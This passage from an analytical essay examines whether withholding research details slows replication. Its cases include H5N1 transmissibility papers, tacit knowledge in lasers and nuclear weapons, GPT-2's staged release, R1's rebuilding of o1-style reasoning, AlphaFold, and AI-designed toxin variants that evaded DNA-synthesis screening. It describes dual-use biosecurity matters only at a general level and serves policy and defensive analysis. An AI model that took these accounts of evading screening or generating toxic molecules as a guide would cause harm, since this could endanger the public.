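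The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was closer to the choice AI reviewers face, because it was about removing details from papers whose conclusions were already known. H5N1 is often lethal to people but does not spread reliably among them. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference that his team had made the virus contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. Both submitted papers, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, examined them.

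In December 2011, the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Lewis and colleagues omit this distinction and say only that the board recommended against publication. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board reversed its position, and *Nature* and *Science* published the papers that spring and summer.

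In its original advice, the board applied the recipe claim almost exactly. Opponents of publication thought that the genetic sequences of the modified viruses would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a dangerous strain. But supporters wanted some of the same information for defence. People who monitor bird flu need to know which mutations to look for, and they would have learned from a redacted paper only that the virus could become contagious. They had reason to worry about the natural virus, which had killed more than half of the 860 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018.

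The reversal doesn't prove that the details were harmless. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments on both sides largely unresolved. Because the journals never printed a redacted version, nobody learned how long redaction would have kept the details secret. Governments put more effort into controlling the research itself. A moratorium halted this type of work, and after officials mostly lifted it, new policies required some proposals to pass a review before receiving funding.

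In the 2013 botulinum toxin case described earlier, the discoverers withheld the crucial detail, the toxin's genetic sequence. A paper dated 2016 reported tests that contradicted their claims. The sequence was a clear example of a data hazard, but Lewis and colleagues doubt that it would have been very useful to an attacker. Even states have found toxins hard to distribute as mass-casualty weapons, and a private group would have needed considerable sophistication to turn the sequence into a weapon. Withholding it also gave the discoverers an advantage over their rivals, which is a problem even if they acted in good faith. A commentary on the later tests warned that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. A reviewer who receives an AI paper with missing code might ask whether the authors would also withhold the code if safety were not a concern.

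### The cases that nobody records

These cases are a biased sample. Lewis and colleagues chose theirs from the best-known disputes in the field, and a dispute becomes well known when someone publishes or tries to. They also mention stories of researchers who made a surprising and possibly dangerous virus, destroyed their stocks and told nobody. If the stories are true, the sample omits the most successful cases of withholding, because those left no record for historians to find.

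Failed misuse is just as hard to count. A group that tries to make a weapon from a published paper and gives up has no reason to announce it, and a government that learns of the attempt may classify what it knows. The known cases could therefore make published information look more useful to attackers than it was, or less useful if successful programmes stayed secret. Even for the Nth Country Experiment, which the US government planned and documented, the crucial evaluation is still secret more than fifty years later.

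Historians have the wartime reports on graphite but still disagree about what publishing one more measurement would have changed. They can rule out some claims, such as that Germany lacked only the right measurement, but they can't say how much later the British or German programmes would have started if Joliot had agreed to delay publication.

### Know-how that papers leave out

People speak more freely about their failures when the technology is an ordinary scientific instrument. The sociologist Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, took advantage of this to study how a new type of gas laser spread. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the laser in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. In summer 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members, along with people at five North American laboratories that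 had helped to pass the technique on. He also looked for groups working in isolation by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in Britain and searching grant applications and citations, but found none.

Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished papers and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Many failed after their first visit and had to go back. One group, a latecomer outside his sample, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser but could not get it to operate and gave up.

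Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists said they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask learned little. People reading these articles were in much the same position as someone reading an AI paper after a reviewer has removed the details. Their failures are good evidence for the recipe claim, at least where the readers are competent and the technology is physical.

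The builders of working lasers also left out details they did not know were important. One laser worked only because of a property of its transformer, and an experienced visitor noticed this property, which people at the time thought insignificant. Builders could also insist on things that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation would have saved about six months and £2,000.

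Collins leaves open the possibility that written instructions can be enough. He mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, which an American laboratory was following when he wrote. The laboratory first telephoned the article's authors to check the measurements, and it changed its plans after the call. He also allows that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory had come within six months of the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Yet the simpler version seems never to have occurred to them, so even for experts the idea was sometimes the hard part.

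The skill that passed between these laboratories is tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast it with explicit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can copy it by impersonal means such as documents or computer files.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi use the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making them. If all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, they say, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to rediscover part of the craft. In an article for The Independent, they recount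 that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes later programmes that also had difficulty working from documents. When the United States opened the Livermore laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original American project. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, but Dennis thinks they hardly sped up Pakistan's programme.

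Each example has another possible explanation. The Livermore designers were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, and the Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry, which would have taken years even with perfect know-how. All these programmes also eventually succeeded. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He values the delay because it gives other governments time to respond.

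A complete recipe can work in one laboratory and fail in another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a harmless procedure has 20 steps, all of which must go right. An expert who performs each step correctly 99% of the time will succeed in about 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰). A beginner who manages 85% per step will succeed in about 4% (0.85²⁰), or one attempt in 26. If each attempt takes a month, the beginner should expect to spend more than two years on a procedure that the expert usually completes on the first try.

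A beginner could do even worse, because an expert who fails can often guess which step went wrong, while a beginner may change a step that was fine. If the text omits something essential because its writers thought it obvious or never noticed it, a reader may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Watching someone do the work for an afternoon can help more than another ten pages of instructions. A 2026 trial with laboratory novices examined whether a language model can replace that kind of help.

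### Software and tacit knowledge

Know-how can move from people into machines. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so a user now needs training on the machine rather than years of practice with the method. An editorial in Nature reports a suggestion that something like the reverse of uninvention is under way in biology, although personal experience remains a barrier to making nuclear weapons from instructions on the internet.

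A published program already incorporates much of its developers' skill. A computer also carries out all 20 steps of a procedure the same way for a beginner as for an expert, so the gap between 82% and 4% largely disappears. If an AI paper comes with weights and a simple program to run them, a lack of tacit knowledge may hardly hold anyone back. Running someone else's code can still be difficult. One of the seven papers with both public code and public data did not replicate even partly when Gundersen and colleagues tested it. But a failed installation usually produces an error message within minutes, whereas a failed laboratory procedure may produce only a bad result several weeks later.

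A reader without the code is more like Collins's laser builders. AI researchers can also be wrong about why their system works. The compression team might credit its formula when the system actually works because the team discarded some photographs. If so, a reviewer who removes the values of a and b but leaves in the description of the photographs has removed the wrong detail, and neither the reviewer nor the team will know.

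Someone rebuilding a small AI system can try a hundred settings over a weekend and measure each result exactly. This gives them a large advantage over the laser builders, who had to machine electrodes. The advantage shrinks as models grow. When a single training run costs millions of dollars, a team can afford few failures, and a colleague who has done such a run before may save the team more money than the published paper does.

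## Language models rebuilt after details were withheld

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. Other groups soon tried to build their own.

### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could write a page or more of coherent prose, but users needed a few tries to get a good sample, and some samples described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

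According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company published a technical paper, test scores, sample texts, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

Everyone therefore had the concept, and proof that it could work, from the first day. The concept was hardly new, since GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI also disclosed that it had collected pages linked from the forum Reddit and kept those whose links had earned at least three points of approval. But the paper gave few details of how the company then cleaned the text.

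OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and release it, but argued that withholding would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it settled on a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the dates and model sizes.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
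|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | a template agreement for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion | code, a program for detecting GPT-2's output |

Replication elsewhere influenced this timetable. When OpenAI released the May version, it argued that many groups could already train something similar. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size copy. There may have been others. Solaiman and colleagues write that they mostly could not find out how far replication efforts had got, because OpenAI often didn't know whom to ask and the conversations touched on proprietary systems.

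Connor Leahy, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, was one replicator. He later helped lead the attempt to rebuild GPT-3. He announced that he would publish his copy, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, a note on testing the model, he argues that even an imperfect copy could save someone a good deal of the computing needed to build a better one. He also thought that releasing his copy would undermine his case for caution.

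Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, came to the opposite conclusion and released a 1.5-billion-parameter version in late August. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they took their code from Grover, the fake-news model described earlier, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and left its hyperparameters almost unchanged. They took the program that splits text into pieces for the model from OpenAI's small release, and used a modified version of someone else's program to collect web pages. They estimated that the computing, which Google donated, would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices.

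The students had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its text. They removed near-duplicates, Wikipedia pages and any document shorter than 128 tokens (words or fragments of words). They tried several times to ask OpenAI about the model and its evaluation, without success. OpenAI later published a sample of its training documents, which ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens. The students had therefore set their minimum too high and had not set a maximum.

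The wrong guess seems to have done little damage to the copy. Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities close to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tested. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. It is a reasonable check on a copy, but it misses some things a reader would notice, and the students ran the comparison themselves.

This is good evidence that withholding the details of GPT-2 gave weak protection against anyone with $50,000 of computing. It is weaker evidence that people can work out a recipe from a concept, because the students found most of the recipe in another laboratory's work. Grover's makers had also withheld their largest model at first, but the code and settings they released were enough for the students. A reviewer who removes the settings from one paper may achieve nothing if a related paper prints settings that work just as well.

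### The effects of the delay

The full model became public about six months later than if OpenAI had released it in February. OpenAI published its own version on 5 November (Synced, 2019), more than two months after the Brown copy became available. Well-equipped groups waited less, since several had private copies by August. People who couldn't train a model had to wait for somebody else's copy. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into three tiers, from unskilled individuals to state-backed groups, and judged that staged release mainly affected the lower two.

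OpenAI was also withholding less at each stage. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts on a ten-point scale. According to OpenAI, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million version, released in August, was therefore 0.19 points below the model OpenAI was still withholding. A propagandist would also value a model that needs less supervision, but the August version clearly offered most of what the full model did.

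It is harder to establish whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but no malicious code or large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The refusal to release the model was a large part of what made it news, so withholding it may have created a small hazard by drawing attention to possible misuse.

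By November, anyone could download the Brown copy, but OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. Low demand therefore seems to explain the lack of observed misuse better than successful secrecy does, at least among unskilled users. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring forums would not have caught a government or a careful criminal group.

In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI had partly addressed this problem in May by publishing about 250,000 sample texts for each combination of model and sampling setting, which let outsiders train detectors without the weights. It also gave four research institutions access to the full model,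 but each agreement took a lot of negotiation. OpenAI said it released the full model in November to improve detection. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's texts, which OpenAI considered too few to rely on the detector alone.

Several groups showed restraint. The Grover team and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, adopted staged approaches like OpenAI's, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that matched what was already public. OpenAI is the main source for this, and it had an interest in finding that others followed its example. Companies may also keep a model private because they hope to sell it. The restraint was also partial, since the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and other developers released models larger than GPT-2 before OpenAI finished its stages.

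Some critics thought the staged release was more valuable as a precedent than as protection. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that it wasn't particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but might give later projects an option to consider. Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI came close to agreeing that it offered little protection. They wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller one, and motivated people could replicate what it had withheld.

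### Matching GPT-2 in 2026

The main obstacle left to the Brown students was the price of computing, which has since fallen to almost nothing. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, maintains *nanochat* (2025), a public program for training small language models, and tracks how quickly it can match GPT-2 on a score that combines 22 tests. He estimates that OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips and cost about $43,000. In a January 2026 post, reproduced by Willison (2026), he reported beating GPT-2's score in about three hours for $73. By March, it took two hours and cost $48.

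These costs are for one successful run at rental prices and exclude the experiments that led up to it. A model that beats GPT-2 on 22 tests may still be worse at something those tests don't cover. Even so, better chips, software and data cut the price almost 900-fold in seven years, and no decision about one paper could have stopped that.

In Karpathy's records, the last improvement came from switching to a dataset that NVIDIA had published, which cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Anyone who didn't know about that dataset would have paid about $18 more, so withholding a detail of this kind hardly matters for a small model. It could matter a great deal for a large one, because the better data would save about $27 million on a $100 million training run if the same proportion held.

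Rebuilding a language model also requires less know-how now. A nanochat user sets only the network's depth, and the program calculates the learning rate and the other hyperparameters. Someone repeating the Brown students' project would no longer need to find a paper with suitable settings.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, which it introduced as a preview in September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 generates a long chain of thought, a written series of steps. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. It also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. It did not describe the rewards, the data or the algorithm, and users saw only a summary of the chain of thought.

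OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the chain of thought, so the secrecy was at least partly commercial. The motive makes little difference to how hard the system was to rebuild.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024. It released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025, about 130 days after the o1 preview, and published the weights and a paper on the method. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and that o1 scored 79.2%.

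DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model that it had already trained. In the simplest version of its method, it gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. For each problem the model generates a group of answers. Each answer then gets a score that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward for that answer, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. With this method alone, DeepSeek raised its model's AIME score from 15.6%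 to 71%.

DeepSeek had published the scoring algorithm in February 2024, in a paper on a small mathematics model, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. DeepSeek was therefore a prepared developer in Bostrom's sense, and might have built something like R1 without the announcement of o1. o1 added evidence that the approach would work well at a large scale, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much that evidence sped up its work.

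Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his remark carries some weight. In the same week as R1, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a report on a comparable model that also relied on fairly simple reinforcement learning. Two teams reached similar methods within months of o1, which suggests that withholding the details was not a strong barrier to well-funded laboratories.

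The announcement still left outsiders much to work out. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought could mean rewarding each step, searching through a tree of possible steps, or only checking the final answer. Researchers at Alibaba built a tree search into a model inspired by o1 in November 2024. DeepSeek reported trying both step-by-step rewards and tree search without success. Its paper therefore gave readers a more specific concept than OpenAI had and helped them avoid expensive alternatives.

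### The dispute over o1's outputs

DeepSeek may also have used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Sacks gave no details, and OpenAI declined to provide any, though it said that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distil American models. Nolan notes that o1's visible answers proceeded step by step, which might have been enough to help a rival even though its full chain of thought was hidden.

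DeepSeek answered the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and so would have included some text generated by other companies' models.

Outsiders can't settle the matter without DeepSeek's training records. Chen's remark and the accusation could both be right, since a company can discover a training method independently and still train on answers from a competitor's model.

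DeepSeek's own results suggest how valuable such answers can be. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which then scored 47% on the AIME. A model of the same size trained on examples that R1 had generated scored 72.6%. For a small model, training on a stronger model's full reasoning thus worked considerably better than applying the reinforcement learning recipe directly. This gives some support to OpenAI's decision to hide the chain of thought. It also means that a company can remove every setting from its paper and still let others copy the capability by training on its product's answers.

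### Replications of R1

R1's paper described the rewards and the order of the training stages, but DeepSeek did not release its training code or data. Within days, other groups began testing the method on models much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

| Group | Date | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley (TinyZero) | January 2025 | up to 3 billion in the main demonstration | learned to search for and check answers in an arithmetic game, for under $30 |
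| Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | January 2025 | 7 billion | rose from about 52% to 77% on a mathematics test, with 8,000 training problems |
| ByteDance and Tsinghua University (DAPO) | March 2025 | 32 billion | reached 50% on the AIME, against DeepSeek's 47% at that size |

The two January projects show how little a reader needed to get some version of the effect, though neither reproduced R1. The Berkeley group worked on a single number game, and the Hong Kong group started from a model that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics. Later in 2025, a team led from the University of Washington gave a Qwen mathematics model of the same size random rewards and still obtained a large part of the improvement that correct rewards produced. Some of the apparent replication may therefore have been skill that the model already had.

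DAPO is a better test of how much the missing details mattered, because the team aimed at a result that DeepSeek had published for a model of the same size. Its first attempt, with the standard algorithm, reached only 30%. The researchers complained that DeepSeek's paper left out key training details. They found four changes that together raised the score to 50%, and published their code and data.

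The gap between 30% and 47% roughly measures how much the undisclosed details mattered to a strong industrial team working from a published method. The team closed the gap within two months of R1's release. A group with less computing power or experience might have stopped at 30%, or concluded that the method didn't work. Once DAPO's code was public, such a group no longer had to work out the missing details itself.

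### Other barriers to rebuilding a model

Computing power explains much of why GPT-3 took longer to replicate than the models in these cases. GPT-2 cost only tens of thousands of dollars to copy. DeepSeek put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, and the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. For anyone who already had a model like V3, reasoning was close to the cost model's "hard idea, cheap to build" case, in which publishing the concept removes most of the protection.

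Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The GPT-2 announcement lists Dario Amodei and Jack Clark among its authors, and both left to help found a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. They would still have known how OpenAI trained its models, whatever its papers left out. The accusation over R1 concerned outputs rather than recruited staff, and the Brown students had no help from inside OpenAI. So staff movement wasn't necessary for either copy, but it may matter more for large training runs.

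Industry-wide figures combine all these influences. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. This gap doesn't measure the delay caused by secrecy alone. An open developer may be late because it has fewer chips, and may catch up by distilling a competitor's model or hiring its staff. It may also reach the same score by a method the leading company never used.

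The estimate also depends on release dates. A closed company that tests a model privately for six months before launch has a longer lead than estimated, and an open developer can finish a model and delay publishing it. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require similar models released at the same time with different amounts of detail, and competitors with equal resources trying to copy them. Companies have no reason to run that experiment with their best models, but researchers can run a similar one by having AI agents try to rebuild the results of ordinary papers.

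## AI research in chemistry and biology with parts withheld

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses machine-learning models to propose potential drugs. Its software normally avoids molecules likely to be toxic. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and three co-authors reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that they had made it search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 that passed their threshold for predicted toxicity. Some were known chemical weapons, and others seemed to be new. The team made none of them, so it did not know whether the new ones were as toxic as predicted.

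Urbina and his co-authors disclosed the result, the concept and a general account of the method, but did not publish the list of molecules. The software was a commercial product, so the company already decided who could use it, and the team said it would restrict access to any models it later offered to outsiders. The team did not claim that this gave much protection. It wrote that it could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them, and others could do similar work with public datasets and open-source programs.

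Whether the announcement was a hazard depends largely on who had already had the idea. Urbina and his co-authors admitted that they had never thought of it, although they had spent years using such models to avoid toxicity. If specialists who had the software had missed the idea, other people had probably missed it too, and the article made it available to all of them. This is the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe, and keeping the molecules secret did nothing to reduce it.

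On the other hand, the team ran the experiment because a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons had invited the company to a conference on how new technology might affect them. Experts on chemical weapons were therefore already asking the question, and a hostile government's experts may well have been too. Such a government also has deadly compounds to choose from without AI. Its difficulties lie more in making and handling them, which a list of predictions doesn't solve. The team agreed that misuse still required some expertise in chemistry or toxicology, but thought machine learning lowered the threshold.

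Governments probably learned little from the announcement. Isolated individuals may have learned more, but they are also the least able to make anything from a list of predicted molecules. The researchers who most needed the warning were other drug designers, and nobody could have warned them without stating the concept. The molecules would have added nothing to the warning, so honest readers lost very little without them. Withholding them may not have protected much either, since anyone able to use the list could probably have generated another.

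### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

The AlphaFold programs give a better measure of how long withholding code delays others, because outsiders had strong reasons to copy the programs and published the dates and scores of their copies. Safety was not the main reason for withholding the code of either program.

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the shape a chain folds into largely determines what the protein does. Working out a shape in the laboratory is slow, so researchers have long tried to predict it by computer. Every two years they test their programs in an assessment called CASP. On 30 November 2020 the organisers of the fourteenth round announced that AlphaFold 2, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, had won. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives its total score as 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington.

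DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at the CASP conference but did not release the full method and code until 15 July 2021, when it published *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The delay seems to have been the usual one between a conference talk and a journal paper.

Baker's group began building its own network before DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio et al., 2021) lists five features of AlphaFold 2 that the group had learned from the conference. For example, the network passed information back and forth between the amino-acid sequence and a map of the distances between amino acids, and DeepMind had trained all of its components together. These features gave the group more than a bare concept but didn't specify how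 the components should exchange information, so the group tried many arrangements. It first built a two-track network, like DeepMind's, and then added a third track that worked on three-dimensional coordinates throughout.

The finished program, RoseTTAFold, entered a continuous public test on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the CASP announcement and two months before DeepMind released its code. Over the next five weeks, it beat every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins.

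RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the CASP proteins. Missing details may explain part of the gap, but Baek and colleagues also had less computing power, which limited the size of their networks. DeepMind had used several processors for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one processor after an initial database search. RoseTTAFold was still accurate enough to help solve four protein structures that earlier methods had failed to solve, so someone who only wants to use a capability may not care that the original is better.

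RoseTTAFold shows what the best-placed outsiders could do. Baker's group had just come second in the world at the same task, so a typical university laboratory would presumably have taken much longer.

DeepMind's release in July 2021 included only the part of the system that makes predictions, according to *HelixFold* (2022), which presents an independent implementation built on different software. Another project, OpenFold, produced a version that outsiders could train. Its developers used it to study how the network handles kinds of structure absent from its training data, which they could not have done with a program that only made predictions.

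### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the structures of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The companies published pseudocode but neither the code nor the weights. Outsiders could use the model only on a website, for non-commercial purposes, with a fixed list of small molecules and at first a limit of ten predictions a day.

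Even the paper's reviewers did not get the code, although one of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, asked for it repeatedly. He then joined Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues in sending the journal a letter of protest, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and pointed out that outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims because the website did not accept new drug-like molecules. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

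The journal and the company explained the missing code differently. *Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal weighs many factors in such decisions, including biosecurity. DeepMind had said that the website balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, told journalists that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and found the added biosecurity risk marginal. An opinion article in Undark says that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason. Before accepting a safety argument for missing code, editors should probably check that the authors themselves are making it.

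DeepMind kept its promise on 11 November 2024, when it released the code and made the weights available for academic use (Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024)). By then others had largely caught up. The start-up Chai Discovery had released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September, and the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance had built similar ones (Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*).

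A team based mainly at MIT followed with Boltz-1, which companies can use as freely as academics. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team started by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the supplement to its paper, then changed what they thought they could improve. In one component, for instance, they reordered the steps and added shortcut connections, which usually make a deep network easier to train. Training took about a quarter of the computing that AlphaFold 3 had needed.

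Besides using the supplement, they trained on the public archive of protein structures and on about 270,000 examples that the OpenFold project had prepared while rebuilding AlphaFold 2. Openness about AlphaFold 2 therefore helped outsiders rebuild its successor, much as Grover's published settings had helped the students who copied GPT-2.

Wohlwend and colleagues found that their model, Boltz-1, performed about as well as Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 had a slight lead in overall accuracy, which they attribute to extra training data for RNA and DNA. Other comparisons favour AlphaFold 3 more clearly. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3 predicted how antibodies attach to their targets much better than its rivals, with a success rate of 47.9%. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* ranks even Boltz-2,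 the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3. Pseudocode was enough for outsiders to build a close copy, but some of AlphaFold 3's performance seems to depend on data or settings that they have not matched.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First disclosure | outline at a conference, November 2020 | paper with pseudocode and a restricted website, May 2024 |
| Independent versions | RoseTTAFold, in public tests by May 2021 | Chai-1, September 2024; Boltz-1, November 2024 |
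| Accuracy of the copies | better than older programs, below the original | close to the original on most tests, behind on antibodies |
| Developer's code | July 2021 | November 2024 |

Strong groups needed roughly four to six months in both cases, although they had far more to work from in 2024. The pseudocode seems to have made the copies more accurate, but it did not obviously shorten the time needed to produce them. The comparison is rough, since AlphaFold 3 was more complicated and many more people knew how to build such programs by then. Some groups may also have worked less urgently once DeepMind promised to release the code.

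According to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), AlphaFold 3's weights are still available only from DeepMind. DeepMind has therefore controlled access to them for more than two years, but this no longer prevents much, because anyone can download a near-equivalent. It is also unclear from this case whether a delay of a few months would have prevented harm if AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, because that would depend on whether anyone had a defence to prepare in the meantime.

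### DNA screening and tiered access

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested the gene for a dangerous protein. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, calls this stage a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes something physical. The software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, so it might miss dangerous AI-designed proteins whose sequences look unfamiliar.

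In 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked with David Baker to test DNA companies' screening. They sent AI-generated variants of one toxin to four companies, and almost all of the variants passed (The Tech, 2025). At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the U.S. National Security Council who had brought their write-up told them that they probably didn't want to distribute it.

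The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* two years later, on 2 October 2025. It reports that thousands of redesigned sequences had escaped detection by screening software. In the meantime, the researchers had worked with the software's makers to improve it. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

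The article describes the concept, the general method and the overall results. The team placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. According to Microsoft, IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whom to approve, and those approved sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can widen access if the danger subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

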